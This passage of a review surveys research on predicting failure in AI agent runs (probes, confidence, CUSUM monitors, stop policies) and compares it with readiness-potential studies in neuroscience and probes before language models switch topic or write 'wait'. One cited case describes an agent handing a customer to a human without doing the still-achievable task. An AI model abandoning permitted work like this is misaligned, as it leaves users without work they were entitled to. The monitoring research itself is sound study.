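| Failure rate only | 0.945 | 0.50 |

The predictors do detect something about the run itself, but slowly. Short runs drop out of the later rows, which could have caused the rise, so the researchers repeated the analysis on only the runs that lasted at least ten turns. The predictors' within-task AUROC still rose, from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. In a second collection of 67,074 runs by a stronger model, it stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through turn 20.

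Linear probes on the models' activations did no better. The researchers replayed runs in which two open models each attempted the same 500 programming tasks ten times, and trained probes after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.51 for both models. The probes could decode other information, identifying the software project with an AUROC of up to 1.00 and the length of the text so far almost perfectly. One model had enough runs to rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55, but not a smaller effect, such as 0.53.

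The same thing happens when models solve mathematics problems. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, rebuilt a probe that reads a reasoning model's activations after only four tokens. Its AUROC was 0.849 across all problems but 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem. Bulut notes that the original study recorded only one attempt per problem. Without multiple attempts at the same problem to compare, even a high pooled score can't show that a probe has learned anything about the attempt.

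None of this proves that the probes in *Doomed from the Start* only recognised hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues didn't test those models or environments, and they found that weaker models fail more predictably. In a comparison of 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The small models that Ruan and colleagues used may well give real early signs of failure, but if so, the result is less likely to carry over to the stronger agents that companies want to monitor.

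Comparing attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty, much as comparing nearby trials in studies of human error reduces the effect of tiredness.

### When stopping a run pays

Knowing which tasks are hard still saves computation, but an operator can use that knowledge before a run starts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token limit. With 2 million tokens for 500 tasks, working through the tasks in turn solved 53 on average. Starting with the tasks that another model had solved most often, relative to the tokens they required, solved 167. A policy given the true success rates in advance solved 173. The token counts came from the complete records, so an operator facing new tasks would have to estimate them.

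The researchers then combined a similar policy with a monitor that could stop a run after five turns. The combination solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks, depending on the budget, although the differences were within the noise. To find out how good a monitor would have to be, they simulated monitors with different within-task scores. Stopping runs began to help at an AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they had tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

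A monitor must be very accurate to be useful, because a false alarm stops a run that would have succeeded and wastes the tokens already spent on it. How accurate it must be also depends on the tasks and the budget. In the collection with the stronger model, even a perfect monitor made no difference until the budget reached 25 million tokens. All these figures come from replayed runs, and a live system might do something more useful than stopping the run, such as asking a person for help.

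Some published scores are also too high because of when the monitor took its reading. One existing system had an AUROC of 0.63 when it took its reading a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.57 when it did so after a fixed number of turns, at about the same depth. The quarter mark is known only after a run ends, so its position reveals the run's final length, which by itself predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.61.

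### Agents that change direction

A run may also be hard to forecast because the agent has not yet settled on the approach that will decide the outcome. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. The agents stated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every step. At the end of the run, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities scored above 0.60, and even at 90 percent of the run, all of them were below 0.70. Because the study measured progress as a share of the run's final length, the kind of leak just described would, if anything, have raised the early scores.

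In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who had become ambassadors, and its confidence fell from 70 to 65. Its confidence was down to 60 when it searched for the laureate, and to 55 when it combined the two clues. The next page it opened was about the right man, Francis Bartels, and its confidence rose to 85. An operator who stopped runs when confidence fell below 60 would have stopped this one just before it found the answer.

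Such changes of direction are common. Li and colleagues detected them by searching for phrases such as "let me try a different approach", and found at least one in 87 percent of runs on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. The correlation between confidence and a correct answer was below 0.15 in the five steps before the last change, and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. The pattern held when they compared questions of similar difficulty. This is hard to use during a run, because nobody knows at the time whether a change of direction will be the last. In their tests, letting the agent finish and retrying when its final confidence was low worked better than intervening midway.

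### Failures without a decisive step

Event-locked averaging needs a moment to align recordings on, and many failed runs don't have one. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for such a moment in simulated customer service, where an agent changes flight bookings or handles shop orders. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. After each step of a failed run, they checked whether the correct remaining actions could still produce that state. The decisive step is the first one after which those actions could no longer produce it.

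Of 596 failures, 66 (11 percent) had a decisive step. In most of the others, the agent gave up. In one airline run, it looked up the customer's details, then transferred the customer to a human without making the requested change. The task was still achievable when it stopped. The rate of decisive steps varied widely, from 2 percent of failures in the shop tasks to 36 percent in the airline tasks and 87 percent in a set of telecom tasks with a different agent.

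How failures are labeled matters for methods that claim to locate the step where a run went wrong. When a failure has no decisive step, the label goes to the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end. On three sets of runs with Llama agents, always picking the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time, without any analysis of the run's contents. On failures with a verified decisive step, the best rule that picks a fixed position was right 44 percent of the time, and random guessing was right 42.5 percent of the time. Averaging activations around the conventional labels would therefore mostly show what happens when a run ends. Such an analysis would at least need to compare failed runs with the ends of successful ones.

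Naagarajan and Streif also built a detector that judges a whole run and needs no examples of failure. For each activation $h_t$, recorded just before the agent acts, it measures the distance from the average activation in successful runs:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert \frac{h_t-\mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each of the $d$ numbers in the vector. The run's score is its largest $z_t$. This had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.716 for simply counting steps. A run with more steps has more chances to produce one large value, and failed runs were longer on average. After the researchers removed the effect of transcript length, the AUROC fell to 0.679. On failures in which no tool had returned an error, it was 0.624, with an uncertainty interval from 0.52 to 0.72.

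These scores still compare different tasks, so difficulty may explain part of what remains. The detector also uses the finished run, so it checks the result rather than forecasting it. Even as a check, it would raise many false alarms. A version that also used the text and tool errors caught 63 percent of failures while flagging 10 percent of successful runs. If 5 percent of runs failed, only a quarter of its alarms would be correct, and if 1 percent failed, only 6 percent of its alarms would be. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the score to decide which runs a person should review first.

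A looser definition gives every failure a starting point. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, had a language model read each failed run and mark the first serious error that the agent never corrected. They trained monitors to treat only the steps from that error onwards as failing. These monitors stopped about 28 percent of successful runs, compared with 87 to 93 percent for monitors trained to treat every step of a failed run as failing. Some of this improvement probably comes from using a threshold of 0.5 in both cases, because a monitor trained with fewer steps labelled as failing predicts lower risks everywhere and crosses 0.5 less often. At a threshold that stopped 20 percent of successful runs, the best monitors caught about 44 percent of failures at or after the marked error.

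As Pan and colleagues acknowledge, the agent might have recovered from the marked error if it had continued differently. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that software agents recovered from their first mistake 76 percent of the time, whether or not they had noticed it. Agents operating a computer recovered 18 percent of the time when they noticed the mistake and 16 percent when they didn't. Even a detector that caught every first mistake would therefore forecast failure poorly in software work.

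### Adding up small changes

When a failure does have a starting point, the change in each step afterwards may be too small to stand out. Engineers have a standard method for this, called the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, applied it to agents without using their activations. A small network learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's text, token probabilities and details such as delays and errors. The size of its prediction error, compared with what is normal in healthy runs, gives a surprise score $z_t$. The cumulative sum is

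$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa),$$

where $\kappa$ is a small allowance subtracted at every step. Ordinary fluctuations are mostly smaller than the allowance, so the sum keeps returning to zero. A lasting increase makes it climb until it passes a threshold and raises an alarm. Dubey set the threshold from the highest sums reached in healthy runs, so that only a chosen share of them, such as 5 percent, would trigger it.

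Here is an invented example with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4. The agent starts to go wrong at step 5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise $z_t$ | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Sum $S_t$ | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The alarm comes at step 9, although no single surprise is above 1.6. A detector that looked at one step at a time would need a threshold of 1.6 or lower to catch this failure. If surprises in healthy runs are independent and follow a bell curve, that detector would raise a false alarm in about 80 percent of healthy 30-step runs, compared with below 10 percent for the cumulative sum.

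The sum reacts with a delay to a change that has already happened, so it is an error signal and is useful only if the run continues for long enough afterwards. Dubey tested the monitor on another project's collection, which included 771 failed runs. When at least nine steps remained after the failure began, the monitor caught 51 percent of failures, compared with 17 percent for a distance measure with no memory. When three or fewer remained, neither caught any. Only 7 percent of the failures left at least nine steps, and 61 percent left three or fewer.

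The monitor also has to be calibrated to each agent's normal behavior. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and used it on another doing the same tasks, its AUROC was 0.53 and it raised false alarms on 75 percent of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the second model raised the AUROC to 0.89. The monitor can also miss an agent that drifts slowly away from its goal, because each step remains predictable from the one before and little surprise accumulates.

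Most of the failures in Dubey's own tests came from faults inserted on purpose, such as corrupted documents or repeated actions, so their starting points were known. Of 30 runs without inserted faults, 11 failed, and in seven of those the agent simply stopped. The monitor can't detect such failures, but a five-line check for an empty or unfinished last step caught all seven. On another set of runs, simple checks, such as recomputing a total from the figures the agent had received, caught 60 percent of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 successful runs. Dubey then returned the flagged runs to an earlier step and told the agent which check had failed. This rescued 45 percent of them, compared with 16 percent when the agent just tried again from the same step.

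## The readiness potential and the ramp that averaging can create

Many failed agent runs have no identifiable moment when they start to go wrong. Averaging the activity before an event can suggest such a moment even when the individual runs don't contain one. The best-known example is the readiness potential, a slow build-up of brain voltage before a voluntary movement. Much of this build-up may come from how neuroscientists select and average the recordings, though for decades they took it for the brain's preparation of the movement, and some took it for an unconscious decision.

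### A ramp before a free movement

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke reported recordings from volunteers who chose when to move. The volunteers had to leave 15 to about 25 seconds between movements and avoid a regular rhythm. There was no stimulus to align the EEG to, so Kornhuber and Deecke aligned it to each movement and averaged the signal that came before. The average voltage near the top of the head grew slowly more negative, starting a second or more before the movement. Kornhuber and Deecke later called this ramp a sign of "planning, preparation, and initiation of volitional acts".

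Benjamin Libet and colleagues (1983) added a way to measure when a person felt the urge to move. Volunteers watched a spot move round a clock face and made one movement per trial. They were told not to plan when to move but to "let the urge to act appear on its own". Afterwards, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge. The ramp began at least 300 milliseconds before the reported urge. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, repeated the task with 16 people and found that the reported urge came on average 152 milliseconds before the button press.

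Many people concluded that the brain starts a movement before the person knows it, and that the feeling of deciding comes afterwards. The argument assumes that people can tell accurately when they felt an urge to move, which critics have questioned. It also assumes that the brain has decided to move by the time the ramp begins.

### A threshold that noise can cross

Schurger and colleagues proposed that the decision comes near the end of the ramp. In their model, the instruction to move at some point raises activity in the motor system to just below the level that triggers a movement. Random fluctuations then determine when the activity crosses that level. The model is a leaky accumulator, a running total that loses a fixed share of its value every second. In each time step it changes by

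$$\Delta x = (I - kx)\,\Delta t + c\,\xi\,\sqrt{\Delta t}.$$

Here $x$ is the total, and $I$ is a constant push towards moving, called the imperative. The leak $k$ pulls the total down in proportion to its size. The noise $\xi$ is a new random number at every step, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one, and $c$ sets its strength. The time step $\Delta t$ is one millisecond. Because the variances of independent steps add, multiplying the noise by the square root of $\Delta t$ keeps the spread after one second the same whatever the step size.

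The fitted values were $I = 0.11$ and $k = 0.5$, with $c$ fixed at 0.1 and a threshold of 0.298. Without noise, the total would rise to $I/k = 0.22$, where the push and the leak balance, and stay below the threshold. With noise, it fluctuates around 0.22 with a standard deviation of $c/\sqrt{2k} = 0.1$. The threshold is only about 0.8 standard deviations above that level, so the total eventually crosses it. In the terms of *Nonstationary Stochastic Dynamics Underlie Spontaneous Transitions between Active and Inactive Behavioral States* (2017), this is random motion in a parabolic landscape, like that of a marble in a shaken bowl.

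The simulated readiness potential comes from the following procedure:

1. Start the total at zero and apply the equation once per simulated millisecond.
2. Stop when the total first crosses the threshold, and count this as the decision to move.
3. Keep the 5,000 steps before the crossing, leaving a gap at the beginning if the run was shorter.
4. Repeat this for 1,000 runs, line them up on their crossings and average them.
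5. Turn the curve upside down, because the readiness potential is negative.

Schurger and colleagues chose the push, leak and threshold to match how long the volunteers waited before moving. With the same values, the averaged curve closely matched the volunteers' readiness potential from 3 seconds to 150 milliseconds before the press ($r^2 = 0.96$). They attribute the last 150 milliseconds to carrying out the movement. The review *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* notes that this places the decision close to when people report the urge, so there is no long unconscious interval to explain.

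### Why the average rises

Coin tosses can produce the same kind of ramp. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly and, after each toss, counts the heads in the last ten. The count hovers around 5. An "event" is any moment when the count is 8.

At an event, 80 percent of the last ten tosses are heads by definition, so the count of heads is 8. One toss earlier, the count included nine of those tosses and one older toss with an even chance of being heads, so it averaged 9 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 7.7. The average was 6.5 five tosses before the event and 5 ten tosses before. It rises in a straight line over those ten tosses, although no toss affected any other and nothing at the start made the event likely.

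When the count is 7, the average count five tosses later is 5 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.5 = 6. A high count tends to fall back, but the event-locked average rises because it includes only the stretches that ended at 8.

The accumulator's ramp is curved because past noise fades gradually instead of dropping out after ten tosses. With a leak of 0.5 per second, a fluctuation shrinks to about a third of its size in two seconds, so the ramp lasts roughly as long as the real readiness potential.

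Schurger and colleagues call this a backward selection bias and say it affects classifiers as well as averages. The selection alone can allow a classifier to distinguish recordings made just before a movement from earlier ones in the same trials. The same would be true of a probe that compares earlier tokens in a run with the tokens just before the language model changes course.

The fluctuations contain some information about what comes next, since a total near the threshold is more likely to cross it soon. *Free Will and Neuroscience* (2016) notes that the readiness potential could be a by-product of this process and still be predictive. But in the model it is mainly a state signal, and Schurger and colleagues suggest that this is why it has worked poorly in brain-computer interfaces that must detect when a user wants to move. The total often approaches the threshold and then falls back,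 and each time the interface may raise a false alarm.

### Interrupting people while they wait

If the motor system fluctuates all the time, it should sometimes be near the threshold even when a person isn't about to move. Schurger and colleagues tested this by adding a click at unpredictable moments to Libet's task. Volunteers had to press the button as soon as they heard it. If the model was right, they would respond fastest when the click came while their motor activity was already close to the threshold.

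In 13 people, the voltage in the half second before the click was more negative for each person's fastest third of responses than for their slowest third. The click was unpredictable, so the volunteers could not have been preparing for it. The researchers also excluded the trials, 4 percent on average, in which people said they had been about to move anyway. Fast responses were no more common late in a trial than early, so a gradual increase in readiness over the trial doesn't explain the difference.

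This is good evidence that slow voltage changes like the readiness potential occur while people are just waiting, and that they affect how quickly people respond. It is weaker evidence that random fluctuations set the time of a free movement. Schurger and colleagues acknowledge showing only that the readiness potential could arise this way.

### Steps that average into a ramp

In the accumulator, the total rises unevenly before it crosses the threshold, but an average can also ramp when every run changes in a single jump. Suppose a signal jumps from 0 to 1 at one of the ten steps before an event, with an equal chance at each step.

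| Step (the event follows step 10) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over runs | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Variance across runs | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0 |

The average climbs in a straight line, but each run is always at either 0 or 1. The average also exaggerates the lead time, because it starts to rise ten steps before the event, while half of the runs don't jump until the last five steps. The variance across runs can distinguish jumps from a gradual climb. If every run followed the average, the variance would be zero throughout, apart from measurement noise. If the runs jump, it rises until half of them have jumped and then falls.

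Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) argued in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* that jumps produced one of the most influential ramps in neuroscience. In the task, a monkey watches moving dots and looks at one of two targets to show which way most of the dots are going. Each neuron in the lateral intraparietal area responds to one part of the scene. While the monkey decides, the neuron's average firing rate climbs if the monkey will choose the target in that part, and falls if it will choose the other. Researchers had commonly interpreted the climb as evidence accumulating towards a decision.

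Latimer and colleagues fitted two models to the spikes of 40 such neurons on individual trials. In the ramping model, the firing rate was a random walk with a steady drift, up to a limit. In the stepping model, the rate jumped once, up or down, at a random time. The stepping model fitted 31 of the 40 neurons better. Both models reproduced the average firing rates fairly well, with the stepping model accounting for 94 percent of their variation and the ramping model for 78 percent. But the stepping model accounted for 40 percent of the changes in variance across trials, while the ramping model predicted those changes worse than a flat line would have.

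Latimer and colleagues also realigned the trials on the time of each inferred step, and the average then jumped sharply. But searching each trial for its most step-like moment and aligning on it could produce a jump from gradual data too. They agree that the realigned averages don't rule out ramping, and rely on the model comparison instead.

### The dispute over the ramping model

In a published comment on Latimer and colleagues' paper, Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) argued that the comparison was unfair. They estimated that the monkeys used only about 70 to 300 milliseconds of evidence from displays lasting 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. The monkeys could have used that evidence at a different time on each trial. The stepping model could place its change at any time, but the ramping model had to start at a fixed time, so a short ramp that started late would look more like a step. They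 also cited an experiment that presented the evidence as a series of shapes. Neurons in the same brain area changed their firing by a different amount after each shape, which is hard to explain with a single jump.

Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2016) replied in *Response to Comment* that these points went beyond their claim that stepping described most of the neurons better than the standard ramping model did. That is a fair defence of the statistics, but it leaves open whether the standard model represented ramping well.

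*Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2016) showed that the comparison was biased against the ramping model. That model had an upper limit on the firing rate but no lower limit. When the rate fell, it kept falling to almost zero, so every late spike counted heavily against the model. Real neurons level off at about 10 spikes per second. When Zylberberg and Shadlen simulated data from the ramping model itself, the comparison correctly identified ramping in all but one case. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the simulated rates, the comparison strongly favoured stepping, even though all the data still came from a ramping process. The original check on simulated data did not reveal the problem because the simulations contained the same unrealistic assumption.

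The group that had proposed stepping later improved the ramping model. In *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (2019), the improved model described about as many neurons as the stepping model did, and the distinction between the two models became less sharp.

Recording many neurons at once reduces the need to infer a trial's course from a few spikes. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues recorded up to 203 neurons together in two monkeys in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, and combined their activity into one weighted sum for each trial. This sum meandered on single trials. Its variance across trials grew with time, and the correlations between its values at earlier and later moments were close to those of a random walk.

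The variance and correlations alone don't rule out steps. If each trial made a single jump, equally likely to go up or down and equally likely to come at any moment, both would exactly match those of a random walk. The meandering course of individual trials is better evidence against steps. It suggests the combined signal changes gradually, but it doesn't show whether each neuron does. As Latimer and colleagues had already pointed out, a population can ramp on a single trial if its neurons step at different times.

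### Windows in which no event followed

Single-trial models and variance help establish a signal's shape. To find out whether the signal is specific to a coming event, researchers also need stretches of recording in which the event did not follow. These stretches should come from the same task and the same part of the trial, because a signal can also depend on time within the trial. The accumulator, for example, rises in the first few seconds of every run.

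Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, included event-free windows in an experiment on free movements. Volunteers waited up to a minute for a cloud of dots to start moving left or right, and earned two pence for reporting the direction correctly. In some blocks they could skip the wait at any time by pressing two keys together, which earned them a penny. In other blocks they had to skip when a cross turned red, at times based on their own earlier skips. The 22 people analysed skipped about equally often in both conditions. On average, they skipped 108 times when they chose the moment, after waits of 7.3 seconds, and 106 times when the cross told them to, after waits of 7.6 seconds.

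The usual ramp appeared before the skips people chose but not before the instructed ones. The voltage's standard deviation across trials also fell more before chosen skips than before instructed ones, starting about one and a half seconds before the press. Part of the fall was an artefact, because the researchers had set the voltage to zero at the moment of the press, which forces the variation there to zero. But they had done this for both kinds of skip.

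The dots started to move at unpredictable times, so the recordings just before that moment served as event-free windows, when people were only waiting. In these windows there was no ramp, and the variability was the same in both kinds of block. The extra consistency was therefore tied to the approach of a chosen skip, not to being free to skip in general. Power in the beta rhythm, at 15 to 30 cycles per second, also fell more before chosen skips. Between 1 and 0.5 seconds before the press, it was 9.3 percent below the earlier baseline for chosen skips and 0.6 percent below it for instructed ones.

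Khalighinejad and colleagues reproduced the difference in variability with an accumulator whose noise decreased before a chosen skip and increased before an instructed one. They suggest that the brain reduces its noise as part of preparing to act. The recordings are more convincing than this explanation, because the model used the same accumulator for instructed skips, with no separate input from the red cross. Schurger and colleagues had instead modelled the click as a sudden push from the accumulator's current level. With such a push, instructed skips would start from widely scattered levels and chosen skips from levels near the threshold. Trials would then become more alike before chosen skips even if the noise stayed constant.

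They also acknowledge that recordings aligned on movements can't show how often the same process starts and then stops without a movement. If that happened often, they would expect partial drops in the beta rhythm earlier in the wait, but none were apparent.

### The case for preparation

The strongest criticism of the noise explanation comes from a simulation of its own equation. In *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) ran 10,000 trials with the published values. By the time the total reached the threshold, the constant push had contributed 0.7 on average and the noise had contributed nothing on balance, with the leak removing the excess. More than half of the runs (52.7 percent) crossed within five seconds, while the average total was still rising. For many runs, it is therefore wrong to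 describe the activity as settling just below the threshold until a random fluctuation pushes it over.

Without the push ($I = 0$) and with a lower threshold, the model still produces a curve shaped like the readiness potential, but its waiting times no longer match those of real people. Bogler and colleagues suggest that the push might represent an intention to move that builds up gradually. However, the push has the same strength throughout the trial, so it helps explain why a person moves at all within about 20 seconds, but not why one movement comes at 6 seconds and another at 9. In the model, only the noise accounts for that difference.

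Their second objection is more serious, because a model with no noise during the trial can also reproduce the waiting times and the readiness potential. In this model, called the linear ballistic accumulator, each trial begins with a random starting level and a random speed, and the total then climbs in a straight line to the threshold. The ramp is therefore present on every trial, and its starting level and speed already determine when the movement will come. The model also predicts faster responses to a click when the voltage is more negative, so the interruption experiment can't distinguish the two models. Bogler and colleagues don't claim that this model is right, only that nobody has measured the supposed fluctuations directly and that whether the decision comes early or late is still an open question.

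Both sides have used a rat experiment, published in 2014, in which the rats waited for a large reward but could give up and take a smaller one. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, counts the results as support for an accumulator, because some neurons behaved like its input and others ramped to a fixed level just as the rat gave up. Bogler and colleagues note that the activity that predicted how long the rat would wait occurred mostly around or before the start of the trial. That fits a waiting time set in advance better than one determined by noise late in the wait.

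In that paper, Schurger also revised the model. Real brain activity drifts slowly, so he replaced the independent noise with noise that is correlated over time, and he treated the readiness potential as the accumulator's input instead of its output. The revised model predicted that the shape of the ramp should depend on how long the person had waited, and that people should report an earlier urge, relative to the movement, after a longer wait. Both predictions held when he reanalysed the 2012 recordings, which is better support than another close fit to the average curve. But noise is less essential in the revised model, because with its values of $I = 0.1$ and $k = 0.6$, the push alone would take the total to 0.167, well past the new threshold of 0.1256.

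Repeating a trial from the start of the ramp would distinguish the two accounts. A preset accumulator would reach the threshold at the same moment every time, while a noisy one would reach it at different moments. This can't be done with a person, but researchers can restart a language model from any token.

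## Signals before a language model switches topic or writes "wait"

When psychologists ask people to name as many animals as they can, they tend to get a few related ones, such as cow, pig and sheep, before the person moves on to another kind. Nothing outside the person sets the moment of the switch, which makes it comparable to the free movements in readiness potential experiments. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, gave the same task to five language models and found internal activity that precedes a switch. Its average rises over several animals, much as the readiness potential rises before a movement.

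### Switches in a list of animals

The models have between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and each wrote 100 lists of animals. Leckie and colleagues sorted the animals into categories, such as water animals and pets, and counted a switch whenever an animal shared no category with the one before it. The lists averaged 36 to 65 animals, depending on the model, and a cluster (a stretch without a switch) averaged 2.2 to 3.2. The rule compares only neighbouring animals, so it misses some changes of topic. An alligator counts as both a water animal and a reptile, so a list can go from shark to alligator to lizard without counting as a switch.

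Classifiers were trained on the residual stream at the token just before each animal, usually a comma, to predict whether the animal would start a new category. In Gemma-2-9B, the largest model, the best AUROC for this one-token-ahead forecast was 0.72. At the new animal itself, the best was 0.87, but by then the animal's name is part of the model's input, so this score measures how well the activations register a switch that has already happened.

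### Reading activations as words

Leckie and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to find out which animals and categories a model was close to naming. The lens translates activations from a middle layer into scores for words. Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

Suppose someone slightly changes the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later tokens, so it alters the final-layer residual stream $h_{\text{final},t'}$ at that token and at every later one. The Jacobian is a matrix of these effects. Averaging it over tokens and over 1,000 prompts gives one matrix for each layer:

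$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its typical effect on the final layer. The model's usual output step then turns the result into a score for every word in its vocabulary.

The lens averages over all later tokens, so it gives little information about timing. A high score for "dolphin" means that such an activation tends to make the model write "dolphin" at some point, which could be the next word or fifty words later. The basic lens also covers only words that are single tokens.

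Leckie and colleagues first counted how many of the lens's 25 highest-scoring words were animals in the current category that the model had not yet named. The fewer there were, the more likely the model was to switch categories. This might happen just because the category was running out, so they tested whether the lens count was more closely related to switching than the number of animals left in the category. In Gemma-2-9B, it was more closely related in most layers. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, it was clearly better only in the last fifth of the layers, where activations are close to the output, and in Qwen2.5-7B it was not significantly better in any layer.

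They also tracked words for whole categories, such as "water". The scores for these words rose before a switch into the matching category, but they also tended to rise before a switch into a different one. The table shows the score before a matching switch minus the score before a non-matching one, which leaves only the part specific to the coming category.

| Difference in lens score | One animal before the switch | At the switch |
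|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.16 | 1.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.12 | 1.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.27 | 1.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.17 | 1.10 |

Three of the models show a small, specific rise before the switch. In Qwen, the difference has the opposite sign from the one expected. The large values at the switch may be partly a reaction to the new animal's name. Leckie and colleagues suggest that several categories compete before a switch until one wins. That would resemble response conflict, but the averages can't establish that categories compete, because two categories' scores could rise in different lists and never in the same one.

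### What the averaged rise shows

The longer rise appears along the direction that separates tokens before a switch from other tokens. Leckie and colleagues measured how far the activations lay along this direction at each animal in a cluster, and found that the value rose on average as the switch approached. They compare this with brain scans showing that activity in the hippocampus and part of the cerebellum increased while people stayed within one category.

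At least four patterns in the individual lists could produce such an average. As with the readiness potential, the value might climb steadily within each cluster, jump at a different point in each, or fluctuate at random and seem to climb only because the lists are aligned on switches. The value might also stay constant within each cluster, and the average might climb only because clusters have different lengths.

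Suppose half of the clusters contain two animals and have a value of 1 throughout, and the other half contain six animals and have a value of 0 throughout. Only the long clusters contribute to the average from six to three animals before a switch, so it is 0. Both kinds contribute for the last two animals, so the average rises to 0.5, although the value never changed within any cluster. Something similar could easily happen in the real lists, since small categories run out sooner than large ones and most clusters are too short to contribute to the early part of the curve.

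The published analyses rule out fewer alternative explanations than the curve suggests. The classifier's AUROC of 0.72 shows that the activations are related to what comes next, because the classifier had to distinguish tokens before a switch from tokens in the same lists that weren't followed by one. The researchers also tested it on categories it had not trained on, so it can't have simply memorised which categories are small. It might still have used the position in the list, if switches become more common as familiar animals run out.

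But this result concerns only the last token before the next animal. The statistical evidence for the longer rise is a regression of the value on the number of animals left in the cluster. A jump at the last animal alone would also produce a significant slope, and so would mixing long and short clusters.

Plots of single clusters would show whether the value climbs gradually or jumps, at least in longer clusters. A cluster of three animals has only three points, too few to show a gradual rise. Comparing clusters of the same length would remove the effect of mixing lengths. Plots of whole lists would also show how often the value rises and falls back without a switch, which matters most for using it as an alarm.

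Steering gives better evidence that the direction affects switching. In Gemma-2-9B, adding the direction at layer 26 raised the share of animals that began a new category from 29 to 70 percent, while adding a random direction of the same strength left it at 29. Subtracting the direction reduced the share to 7 percent, compared with 32 for a random direction. But the effect varied a lot between layers. At layer 20, adding and subtracting the direction both increased switching. In Llama-3.1-8B, random directions nearly doubled the switching rate at some layers.

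The added vector was also half as long as the average residual stream vector in most of the models, which is a large disturbance. One sample list with little switching includes cow and goat four times each in its first 21 animals, so the low switching rate may come partly from repetition. Steering therefore shows that the direction can change the switching rate, but not that it builds up before a natural switch.

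### Latents and directions before "wait"

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they often interrupt it with "Wait" to check or redo a step. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for latents that influence whether this word comes next in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B further trained to reason. They got these latents from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained jointly on the reasoning model and its base version. They cut off the model's reasoning just before a "wait" and estimated how much ablating each of the 32,768 latents would change the word's probability. They kept the 50 latents that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most.

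Latents that raised the probability of "wait" were mostly active on words like "wait" and "but", and steering with them often produced only a string of "wait"s. Latents that lowered it were more varied. On a problem about three primes that add up to 100, steering with individual latents could make the model return to its first approach, write that it didn't know, or conclude its answer. On 100 mathematics problems, steering with one latent reduced accuracy from 81 to 61 percent, while three others left it between 79 and 84 percent.

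These latents help to explain how the model writes "wait", but they don't predict it better than the model's output does. Troitskii and colleagues selected them for their effect on the probability of the next token, and anyone can read that probability directly. They made the selection using only texts that ended just before a "wait", without comparing these with similar moments when the model carried on.

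Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied earlier activations in the same reasoning model. They had GPT-4o mark the sentences where the model backtracked, or gave up one line of reasoning for another. To find a direction for steering the model, they averaged the activations from 13 to 8 tokens before backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted the overall average. Steering with this direction made the model write "wait" and "hmm" more often, and it worked better than a direction from the moment of backtracking.

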